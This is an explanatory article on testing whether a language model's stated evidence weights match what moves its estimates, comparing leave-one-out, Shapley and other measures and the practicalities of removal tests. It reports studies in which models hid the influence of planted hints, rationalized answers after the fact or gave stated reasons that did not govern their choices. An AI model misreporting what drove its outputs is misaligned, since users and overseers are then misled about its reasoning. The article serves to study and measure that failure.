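# Testing whether a language model's stated evidence weights match what moves its numerical estimates

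## What an itemized estimate claims

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, for numerical estimates such as the probability of an event, a patient's risk of disease, or the length of a prison sentence. They can also ask for an itemized account that lists the evidence and how much each item influenced the estimate. For example, a user gives a model three news articles and asks how likely an event is. Its answer lists a starting estimate of 30%, an increase of 20 points from article A, an increase of 2 from article B, a decrease of 5 from article C, and a final estimate of 47%.

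Taken literally, this list is a claim that reading article A raised the model's estimate by 20 points and reading article B hardly changed it. Each figure is a stated weight, the influence the model says an item had. Anyone can check a stated weight, without knowing anything about the event, by running the model again without article A and measuring how far the estimate moves. That change is the estimate's actual sensitivity to article A. Whether article A should count for 20 points is a separate question about the world, and the model could be right about one and wrong about the other.

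A forecaster's client needs the claim about the model to be true. If the newspaper retracts article A the next morning, the client will conclude from the list that the forecast should drop to about 27%, and may trade on it. Ordinary prose does not let the client work out such a change. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, point out that a user can read a model's rationale for a forecast but cannot isolate the effect of any one piece of evidence. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe forecasting agents that weigh their findings in prose and then attach a probability without a calculation connecting the two, which makes errors hard to trace once the event has resolved.

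A doctor who knows that the laboratory botched a blood test can use the test's listed weight to decide how much to adjust the estimate. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that doctors who accept unfaithful explanations unchecked may choose the wrong treatment and harm patients. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but misreports the model's reasoning may be the worst case. The judge could discount a listed factor but not the one that drove the prediction.

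### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An itemized account needs a third property, accuracy, which means that the items are true and bear on the question about as strongly as listed. Small changes to the example produce each property without the other two.

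Suppose article A is a horoscope. The model writes that the horoscope added 20 points, and when the user deletes it the estimate does fall by 20. The account is faithful, though no sensible reader finds it convincing and the horoscope carries no information about the event. Something close to this turned up in an experiment by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They slipped one fabricated, misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 forecasting questions. On 81.2% of them the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. Its reasoning was candid about the article's influence and wrong about the world. (The fabrications looked like real news, so unlike the horoscope they could have fooled a reader too.)

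Suppose article C is a dry regulatory filing that makes the event less likely by exactly the amount listed. A lay reader thinks the filing is irrelevant, and the model's estimate is the same with or without it. The model's account is then accurate about the filing's weight as evidence, but it neither seems plausible to the lay reader nor describes what moved the estimate.

People worry about explanations that are plausible but don't reflect what moved the estimate. Suppose the model credits Article A, a well-written but mistaken report, with 20 points. The reader is convinced, but deleting the article doesn't change the estimate. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a convincing reason that did not govern the model's choice. They gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women.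 The model chose to drive on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it swerved, though the numbers were still equal.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted words over the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. They conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the performance of its users can measure faithfulness.

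An accurate list of a model's evidence weights may show poor judgment. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics moved models as far as sources with valid ones, to within 0.03 on the study's scale, whether or not the models reasoned first. To report its weights accurately, such a model would have to give a source with impossible statistics nearly the same weight as a valid one.

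### How a model writes the number and the list

A language model receives a text called a prompt, which here contains the instructions, the question and the three articles. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, a program draws one according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the step on the lengthened text. Because of this drawing, called sampling, the same prompt may give 47% on one run and 44% on the next. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

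The model generates both "47%" and "article A added 20 points" by this same procedure. It keeps no separate record of influences to copy the list from, and nothing in the procedure forces the list and the number to agree. If the number comes first, the model writes the list with 47 already in its context and can easily make the entries sum to 47. If the list comes first, the model may well add up the entries, so that the total depends on them. But the entry for article A may itself be 20 because the model was already heading for an estimate in the high forties.

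Developers sometimes give a model a question with its finished answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies this practice. The visible answer shapes the reasoning, and trying to prevent this by suppressing the answer's content tied the reasoning to the answer more closely.

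Models also do this without being asked. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question and recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A simple classifier could usually predict the answer from that activity. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 98% of the time. On logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most of the models, it did so only 69 to 88% of the time. The researchers then pushed the internal activity towards the wrong answer while the model wrote. Sometimes the model stated falsehoods that supported the wrong answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. The models were small and the questions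 were yes-or-no, but Sarfati and colleagues found that forecasts are also largely fixed before reasoning begins.

A list written after the decision can still be correct, but the timing means it isn't guaranteed to be. For example, someone who bought a house for its garden can truthfully say so a year later.

### Early tests and what followed

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, such as worked examples that pointed towards a particular answer. Models followed the bias, but their chains of thought justified the answer on other grounds and didn't mention it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning text short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, to see whether the final answer changed. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science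 questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) relied on its reasoning more than one with 175 billion did, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without it.

Later work went back to planted hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *LEAP*) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text and 28.6% of their final answers. That gap matters for itemized accounts because the list a client reads is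 normally part of the final answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the whole approach, arguing that any short explanation of a large computation leaves things out, and that an account that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When given 16 attempts per question instead of one, a small Gemma model mentioned a hint attributed to a Stanford professor at least once on close to 90% of questions. Extra attempts hardly helped for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers. The objection is fair for free prose, though a user who reads only one explanation gets little benefit from what the other fifteen mention. It is much weaker for a list like the one in the example. The entries in that list account for the entire change from 30 to 47, so an unlisted influence of any size makes at least one of the figures wrong,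 unless other unlisted influences cancel it.

More encouragingly, Mayne and colleagues found that, across 18 recent models, an observer who had read a model's explanation predicted its answers to related cases better than one who had seen only the original answer, though 5 to 15% of the explanations misled every observer. Researchers cannot directly observe the process that a faithful explanation should match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they therefore rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. This approach suits numerical weights because a stated weight of 20 can be off by 1 point or by 19.

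### Four kinds of account

Few experiments test a list of numbers like the one in the example. Most test something looser.

| Kind of account | What the model might write | What a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical weights | A +20, B +2, C −5 | the direction and size of each influence |
| Ranking | A mattered most, then C, then B | the order |
| Cited passages | "based on articles A and C" | whether the cited items moved the estimate and the others did not |
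| Free reasoning text | "A is strong evidence, though C gives some pause" | whatever a reader can extract from the wording |

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as condos according to preset preferences, then asked the models for the numerical weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the researchers estimated from the models' choices. Correlation ignores the overall scale of the weights, so a model that reported double the correct value for every weight would still score 1. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models which attribute mattered most to a choice and, in a separate conversation, asked them to score each of the four attributes from 0 to 1. The attribute a model named matched the one that best explained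 the choice, under a formula fitted to the model's earlier decisions, about 61% of the time. The highest-scored attribute on which the two options differed matched it about as often. Both studies concern choices between two options, so neither shows directly how well a model can report what moved a probability.

Some working systems fall between these kinds. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and test environment for forecasting agents, has the model keep a ledger of established facts. Each entry lists which outcomes the fact makes more or less likely, but not by how much. Under the instructions, the model's probabilities "should follow from" the current entries, but only a test can show whether they do.

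### Odds, log odds and likelihood ratios

Percentage points are a poor unit for the strength of evidence, so many studies use odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and 50% corresponds to odds of 1.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.29, which raises the probability from 30% to 56%. A ratio below 1 lowers the probability, and a ratio of 1 does not change it. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −0.85, the evidence adds 1.10 (the logarithm of 3), and the result is 0.25, which is again 56%.

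In these units, the model's stated weights are odds multipliers of 2.33 for article A, 1.08 for article B and 0.82 for article C. The same 20 points would correspond to a different multiplier elsewhere on the scale. Going from 75% to 95% multiplies the odds by 6.3, so when a model credits two articles with 20 points each, those points may represent very different strengths of evidence. A stated weight expressed as a multiplier may still match neither the article's real likelihood ratio nor its effect on the model.

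Multiplying the ratios together is correct only if the items are independent given the outcome, as Cao and colleagues note. News articles often aren't independent. The *Forecast-Dojo* instructions have the model note cases such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release", and the method of Chen, Zhao and colleagues keeps one item from each group that shares a source. If article B merely repeats article A, a report of 20 points for A and 2 for B may be fair if the model considered A first. If it had considered B first, it might have given the 20 points to B.

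## What it means for evidence to have a given weight

In the running example, articles A and B do report the same news. Suppose the user runs the model on every combination of the three articles. Assume for now that the model gives the same estimate whenever the user repeats a prompt.

| Articles in the prompt | Estimate |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| A | 50% |
| B | 50% |
| A and B | 52% |
| C | 25% |
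| A and C | 45% |
| B and C | 45% |
| A, B and C | 47% |

These eight numbers fully describe how adding or deleting whole articles changes the model's estimate, but they don't give article A a single weight. Adding A to an empty prompt raises the estimate by 20 points, while deleting it from the full prompt lowers the estimate by 2. The model's stated weight of +20 for A is correct if "weight" means the effect of the first change, but not if it means the effect of the second.

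### Four measures of an article's effect

In the formulas below, v(S) is the estimate when the prompt contains the articles in S, N is the set of all three articles, and ∅ is the empty set. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods of explaining a model differ in three choices: how they remove a piece of the input, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into a score for each item. The four measures here differ only in the last choice.

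The leave-one-out effect of an item i compares the full prompt with the prompt that lacks i:

v(N) − v(N without i)

This is 47 − 45 = +2 for A, also +2 for B, and 47 − 52 = −5 for C. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

The added-alone effect starts from the other end, with no evidence at all:

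v({i}) − v(∅)

It gives +20 for A, +20 for B and −5 for C.

The reading-order effect adds the articles in the order in which they appear and credits each with the change it makes on arrival:

v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before it)

A takes the estimate from 30 to 50, B from 50 to 52, and C from 52 to 47, so the effects are +20, +2 and −5.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among partners, averages that change over every possible order. Three articles can arrive in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 20 points each time; in the other three B has already delivered the news and A adds 2. The average is 11. The same holds for B, and C takes away 5 points whenever it arrives. The usual formula groups the orders by the set S that is already in place when item i arrives, where n is the number of items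 and |S| the number in S:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S that lacks i

For A, the four weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}, so φ(A) = 20/3 + 2/6 + 20/6 + 2/3 = 11.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +2 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| Added alone | +20 | +20 | −5 | +35 |
| Reading order | +20 | +2 | −5 | +17 |
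| Shapley value | +11 | +11 | −5 | +17 |
| The model's list | +20 | +2 | −5 | +17 |

The model's listed weights exactly match the changes in its estimate when the evidence is added in reading order. But A's listed weight is ten times its leave-one-out weight, and B's is 18 points lower than its weight when added alone.

The estimate rose by 17 points, from 30 to 47. Reading-order effects always sum to the total change because the intermediate estimates cancel, as in (50 − 30) + (52 − 50) + (47 − 52) = 47 − 30. Shapley values average these effects over all possible orders, so they also sum to the total change, a property known as efficiency. Leave-one-out and added-alone effects may not. However, reading order gives A and B different effects even though swapping them would not change any number in the first table. B's effect of "+2" does not mean that B is weak evidence, since B alone moves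 the model's estimate to 50%.

The Shapley value treats interchangeable items alike, and the weights it assigns sum to the total. It is the only measure that meets a short list of such conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this uniqueness does not by itself identify one true weight, because the theorem applies only once someone has decided what v(S) means. Removing an article could mean shortening the prompt, substituting a placeholder, or averaging over other articles that could have been there. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different versions in use gave very different results, and that some gave weight to inputs the model never used.

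I would be a mistake to look for the right measure without asking what the number is for.

 
Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, make this point about statistical models with correlated inputs. Measures of the leave-one-out kind suit someone deciding which inputs to collect or drop, since they treat shared information as redundant. Someone who wants to know which inputs carry the signal is asking a different question. The client whose newspaper retracts article A needs the leave-one-out effect, and should expect the forecast to fall to 45%, not to the 27% that the list suggests. If the newspaper retracted A because the news was false, B is wrong as well, and the relevant estimate is the 25% the model gives with both gone. A client who can afford only one article would want the added-alone effects. (Regression weights, which summarize many cases instead of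 one, are a further meaning.)

The number of prompts required also influences the choice. Leave-one-out needs one extra prompt per item, while exact Shapley values need every subset, which for ten articles means 1,024 prompts. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, tried a compromise that runs all the subsets within a short window of neighbouring items and keeps everything outside the window in place. A window of one item gives leave-one-out effects, and a window covering all the items gives Shapley values. For window sizes in between, the scores need not sum to the total, and interchangeable items can get different scores.

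### Redundancy and interactions

The measures disagree about A and B because the two articles overlap. Their interaction is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) = 52 − 50 − 50 + 30 = −18

Separately the articles add 20 points each, which would make 40, but together they add only 22. For a set of any size, the inclusion-exclusion formula adds and subtracts the estimates for all its subsets T, with alternating signs:

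I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over every subset T of S

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses this formula to find combinations of symptoms that matter jointly. In the running example, the formula gives zero for A with C, B with C, and all three together.

The measures differ only in how they treat the −18. Added-alone effects leave it out, so they sum to 35, which is 18 too high. Leave-one-out counts it in full for both A and B, so its effects sum to −1, which is 18 too low. Reading order assigns all of it to whichever article comes second, and the Shapley value assigns half to each.

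Interactions can also be positive. Naudot and colleagues give the example of two items that do nothing separately but together raise the output from 0 to 1. Deleting either one returns the output to 0, so leave-one-out credits each with the whole effect, and the credits sum to 2. A leaked memo that refers to a merger only by a code name, and an article explaining the code name, could work this way. A large interaction does not necessarily mean that the model has made an error. Liao and colleagues note that two findings that both point to asthma may properly count for less together than their separate effects suggest. In their audit, looking at findings one at a time missed most of the interactions and retained 18.0% of the strength of the largest ones.

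Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched long reports and papers for further copies of the facts needed to answer questions about them. One question depended on a survey figure of 92%, which appeared in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34. For about a fifth of the questions in their main test sample, they found a copy of a needed fact outside the location the benchmark's makers had marked as the evidence. A human review suggested the true share was nearer a third.

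They then covered the marked location and asked four models again. When a copy of the fact remained in the input, 76 to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20 to 53% did. Between 41 and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was covered but not when every known copy was, so covering one location would not have revealed that these answers depended on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model and measure whether answers were right, not probabilities, but the problem is the same as with articles A and B.

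Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a deletion test can confuse. The first is whether the answer depends on a particular passage, which we can test by deleting that passage. The second is whether it depends on the fact, which we can test only by deleting every copy. Deleting both A and B, which carry the same news, changes the estimate by 47 − 25 = 22 points, while deleting either article alone changes it by 2. The third is which copy the model used, and no pattern of deletions can reveal that. The eight estimates therefore can't confirm or refute a model's claim that it took the news from A and not from B.

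Other work finds the same failure of leave-one-out. *ModelLens*, a system for choosing among AI models,

 relies on both a model's name and its description, and the *ModelLens* paper (2026) reports that each helps considerably by itself but adds less once the other is present. In a team of AI agents with duplicate members, according to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing one agent leaves a clone that can do its work, so leave-one-out gives neither of them credit.

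An itemized account can avoid the problem by combining A and B into one entry. By all four measures, that entry is then worth +22 and C is worth −5, for a total of 17.

### Percentage points or log odds

Suppose one article moves an estimate from 50% to 60%, a second moves it to 90%, and a third moves it to 95%. The third article has the smallest effect in percentage points (5, against 10 for the first), but the first has the smallest effect in log odds (0.41, against 0.75 for the third). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a similar change in a trained model, whose most important features rank differently on the two scales.

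Percentage points are useful for someone pricing a contract that pays $100 if the event happens, because a 5-point change is worth $5 whatever the starting probability. Odds are more useful for a patient whose risk of a rare disease goes from 0.1% to 1%, because the change is less than one point but the odds rise about tenfold.

Whether two articles interact also depends on the scale. Suppose two independent articles each have a likelihood ratio of 9 and the starting estimate is 50%. Either one alone raises the estimate to 90%, and both together raise it to 98.8%. Their interaction is zero in log odds, as it should be for independent articles. In points it is −31, because the estimate cannot exceed 100%, and this could be mistaken for heavy redundancy. The overlap between A and B also appears in log odds, where each alone adds 0.85 and their interaction is −0.77. Article C, which had no interaction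 with A in points, has a small one in log odds.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the scale. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, calculated Shapley values for a simple statistical model with two inputs and found that an input's value could be positive in probability but negative in log odds. Suppose article X raises an estimate from 50% to 56% when it comes first, but lowers it from 95% to 90% when it comes after article Y. Its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, which is +0.5 points in probability but −0.25 in log odds. A leave-one-out effect has the same sign on both scales because it is a single change, and log odds always rise with probability.

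Kumar and Chandran also consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank accepts a loan application. If the client in the running example buys only when the forecast reaches 50%, the client doesn't buy with the full set of articles, which gives 47%. Deleting A or B doesn't change that decision, but deleting C raises the forecast to 52% and the client buys. By leave-one-out, only C matters to the decision.

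### Estimates that vary from run to run

So far we have assumed that the model gives one fixed estimate per prompt. Real models sample their answers, and Naudot and colleagues worked out how this affects the Shapley value's guarantees. Efficiency fails if the user runs the model afresh for every comparison. The Shapley values add up to the total change in the estimate only because each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these may not cancel if they come from separate runs of the same prompt.

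Suppose the model returns 47% for the full prompt when the user calculates the values for A and B, but 44% when the user calculates the value for C. C's effect when added last becomes 44 − 52 = −8, which brings its Shapley value to −6. The three values now sum to 16, but the total change is 17 in one run and 14 in the other.

Storing one estimate for each subset and reusing it makes the values sum exactly again. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing estimates can make the model look steadier than it is. Averaging several runs shrinks the discrepancy but removes it only if the user stores and reuses the averages.

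Two other guarantees are conditional. Two items get the same value if their measured effects are the same in every subset, and an item gets zero if its measured effects are all zero. Noisy estimates will rarely meet those conditions, so an article the model ignores will usually get a small positive or negative value. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, checked a standard method of estimating Shapley values that meets the conditions on average. The method missed them by some margin in every test, which the study attributes to measurement noise. A stated weight of zero can therefore be correct even if the measured weight is 0.4.

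### Whether the model knew which weight to report

The question "How much did each article move your estimate?" has at least four correct answers, depending on how the effect is measured. It seems unfair to call a model unfaithful because it reported how its estimate changed as it read each article in order, while the tester measured how the estimate changed when each article was left out.

Some published tests are open to this objection. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) asked four small open models whether features such as a company's financial ratios would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on "the classification task". It compared the answers with the direction of each feature's Shapley values in the models' own predictions. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. But the question mentioned neither Shapley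 values nor the model's own predictions, so a model could reasonably have thought it was about which companies go bankrupt. In that case the test measured whether the model's predictions matched its beliefs about bankruptcy, not whether it could report what moved those predictions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation can change the prediction. That is a good reason to keep the request for a list in the prompt when deleting an article, but it does not rule out the comparison.

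The objection has limits even when the question is vague. In the running example, the list's entries add up to 17, the difference between its starting estimate of 30 and its final estimate of 47, so they cannot be leave-one-out or added-alone effects, which sum to −1 and 35. If such a list matched neither the reading-order effects nor the Shapley values, it would be hard to defend under any of the four measures. Under all four, A and B raised the estimate and C lowered it, so the choice of measure could not explain why a model got a direction wrong.

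A better reply is to state the counterfactual in the question. The user can ask, "If I deleted article A and kept B and C, what probability would you give?" The correct answer is 45%, and a model that answers 27% has misreported its own behaviour, whatever definition of "weight" it uses. The user can get Shapley values by asking for the estimate under each subset of articles and doing the averaging. Researchers already use questions of this form for planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asks models, "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?", and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state what the new answer would be.

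Clearer instructions have not been enough to make models accurately report what influenced their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with added information, such as a user's suggested answer, and had them end with a line naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four runs without it. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. An open model still scored 0.51 when told to name information only if its answer would change without it. Training four open models on the results of the runs without the added information raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The open models therefore failed mostly for reasons other than not knowing the definition, though the frontier models' scores come from the less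 explicit instruction.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models one of two inputs and asked what they would answer if they had both. For example, a model saw a film's plot summary without its poster and predicted which genres it would name if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing input. The answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 78 of 80 settings and never changed in the other two. For films, the typical change rate was 70.1%, while the typical predicted rate was under 10%.

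Predicting the effect of an unseen poster is harder than reporting the effect of an article one has just read. But the models also made errors when they had both inputs and had to say what they would have answered from each one alone. Their answers implied that neither input was enough by itself for 14.3% of films, while the actual figure was 38%.

The prompt's wording affected the models' predictions. The original prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two of the models, the typical predicted change rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across the four alternative wordings, the models still predicted too little change in 52 of 64 settings.

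## How a removal test is run and scored

Anyone who can run the model can check the answer once it is clear which change the question is about. The tester asks for an estimate and an itemized account of the evidence behind it, decides what counts as one item, edits one item, reruns the model in a fresh context, repeats the runs, and compares the shifts in the estimate with the stated weights. A careless choice at any step can lead the tester to reject a faithful account or accept an unfaithful one.

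### Asking for the account and fixing the items

The model should give its estimate and its list of evidence weights in the same answer, because weights that move a starting estimate of 30% to 47% don't describe a run that ended at 40%. The wording of the request also matters. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used six prompt patterns and considered it a significant problem if even one produced unfaithful explanations, since ordinary users may not question what they get. They also point out that a failed test is less informative than a passed one, because another wording or another run might have produced a faithful explanation.

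Each item removed must match an entry in the model's list of weights. Forecasting studies usually remove whole articles, and some medical studies remove the passages a model cited. If a model credits "the polling" with 8 points and three articles mention polls, deleting one article doesn't test that entry. The tester should also decide how to divide the text before seeing any results, because one can often find a division that makes the model's account look good. Liao and colleagues chose eight findings per case in their largest dataset and varied only those.

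### What each kind of edit asks

Suppose a patient's record includes "no chest pain" and a model estimates the risk of a heart attack at 11%. The tester can edit the chest pain finding in at least four ways.

| Edit | What the record now contains | What the new estimate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing about chest pain | What if nobody had mentioned chest pain? |
| Marker | "chest pain: not specified" | What if the model could see that this information was missing? |
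| Reversal | "chest pain" | What if the opposite were true? |
| Rewrite by a second model | chest pain, with related details changed to fit | What about a believable patient who had chest pain? |

As Liao and colleagues note, deleting "no chest pain" makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. Reversing the finding can therefore change an estimate much more than deleting it. Suppose the risk is 20% when nothing is known about chest pain, and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 for its absence and 3 for its presence. The odds are then 0.25 with no information, 0.125 without chest pain and 0.75 with it, which correspond to risks of 20%, 11% and 43%. A model that followed these ratios would raise its estimate by 9 points after a deletion and by 32 after a reversal. If the model had given "no chest pain" a weight of −9, a tester who reversed the finding would wrongly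 conclude that the model had understated the finding's influence by a factor of more than three.

Replacing a value with a marker such as "Not measured" isn't neutral either, because a missing result can itself be evidence. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, and they typically reserve the invasive arterial blood gas test for patients in acute respiratory distress. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked models for the risk of death of 500 coronary care patients. Some prompts left out missing laboratory values and others listed them as "Not measured". The models did not make good use of the markers alone, but they adjusted their estimates when instructed to consider what was missing. Whether a marker acts like a deletion may therefore depend on the rest of the prompt.

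*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are often poor at finding what has been cut from a text, but improve substantially when placeholders mark the gaps. Deleting an article without a marker therefore comes closer to the case in which the model never had it. Madsen and colleagues preferred a redaction marker because they were removing single words, and deleting those can leave a sentence ungrammatical. They also let the model answer "unknown", which works for classification, but in a test of numerical estimates each "unknown" gives the tester no shift to measure.

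Changing one fact can also make a record contradict itself, for instance if a later note describes the patient as free of cardiac symptoms. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of systems that match patients to clinical trials, handles this with two additional models. When a system classifies a patient as ineligible, one model makes the smallest edits to the patient's chart that would remove the obstacles the system listed. A second model checks that those obstacles are gone, that other facts relevant to eligibility are unchanged, that no new obstacle has appeared, and that the chart still makes clinical sense. The original system then reassesses the edited chart, and its decision should change if it had listed all the real obstacles.

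Without such checks, a model asked to edit a case may change too much. Mayne and colleagues criticized earlier tests for using random word insertions and loosely controlled rewrites, which often produced irrelevant or unrealistic cases. They instead searched a dataset for cases that differed from the original in only a few features.

### Side effects of an edit

Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers have long worried that they can't tell whether the lost information or the strange input changed the answer. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for a given trained model, the edit did cause the change. Their concern is that people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output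 on strange input also depends on chance factors, such as the random values its parameters had before training.

They give the example of a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. If the word is replaced with a mask symbol that never occurred in training, every importance score depends on the model's output for an input it was never trained to handle. Their remedy is to train the model on copies of its inputs with most of the words missing, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can choose edits that leave ordinary text. A prompt with two news articles is about as ordinary as a prompt with three, so removing whole articles causes much less of this problem than removing single words.

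Deleting an article also affects the others. If the prompt numbers its articles and the tester deletes the first, either the second becomes number one or the numbering starts at two. The second article also moves up in the prompt, and position can affect the model's answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document supporting an answer and one opposing it. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first. A tester can keep the original numbers, or replace the deleted article with an irrelevant one of similar length. Shuffling the articles between runs averages out the effects of position, but the result no longer describes the specific order the user saw.

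A model may still know what a document says from training after the document is deleted from the prompt. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) asked questions about 400 passages with and without the passage. In 54 cases (13.5%), the model gave the same correct answer either way, with almost no variation between runs. In another 41, it was right with the passage and consistently gave the same wrong answer without it. If a forecasting model already knows the news in article A, deleting the article will barely move the estimate. A stated weight of +20 then overstates the article's effect, although the fact itself may well matter that much. Reversing the fact in the article can help, because a model that ignores the article will give the same estimate for both versions.

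### Reruns and noise

The rerun has to take place in a new session. Madsen and colleagues warn that a chat model may otherwise give a different answer only because the user has just asked it for an edit that would change the answer. The deleted article would also still be in the old session. All other instructions, including the request for a list, should stay the same, and any feature that carries memories between conversations should be off.

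Many removal tests only check whether the answer changes. Madsen and colleagues asked models which words were needed to classify a text, hid those words, and checked whether the model could still classify it. The results varied by model, task and type of explanation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of check. Testing a numerical weight requires more, because the tester has to measure how far the estimate moves despite sampling noise.

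Suppose the model's estimates for a given prompt have a standard deviation of 8 points, meaning that they typically land about that far from their average. If the tester runs each version of the prompt n times and subtracts one average from the other, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

8 × √(2/n)

With three runs per version, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points. Deleting an article that has no effect will therefore appear to move the estimate by about 5 points on average, up or down. (For normally distributed errors, the average absolute error is 0.80 times the standard error.) A tester who tries nine such articles and reports the largest shift will typically report about 11 points.

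Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 32 runs per version. The running example has a full prompt and three deletions, so the tester needs 128 runs. These runs are enough to check whether article A moves the estimate by 20 points, but not whether article B moves it by 2 points or not at all. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 128 runs per version, or 512 in all. The tester can reuse the runs of the full prompt for every comparison, but if their average is too high, every leave-one-out effect will be too high by the same amount.

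Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces this noise by making its word choices less random. It can also change the behaviour being tested if users normally run the model at a higher temperature.

### Matched controls and test-retest floors

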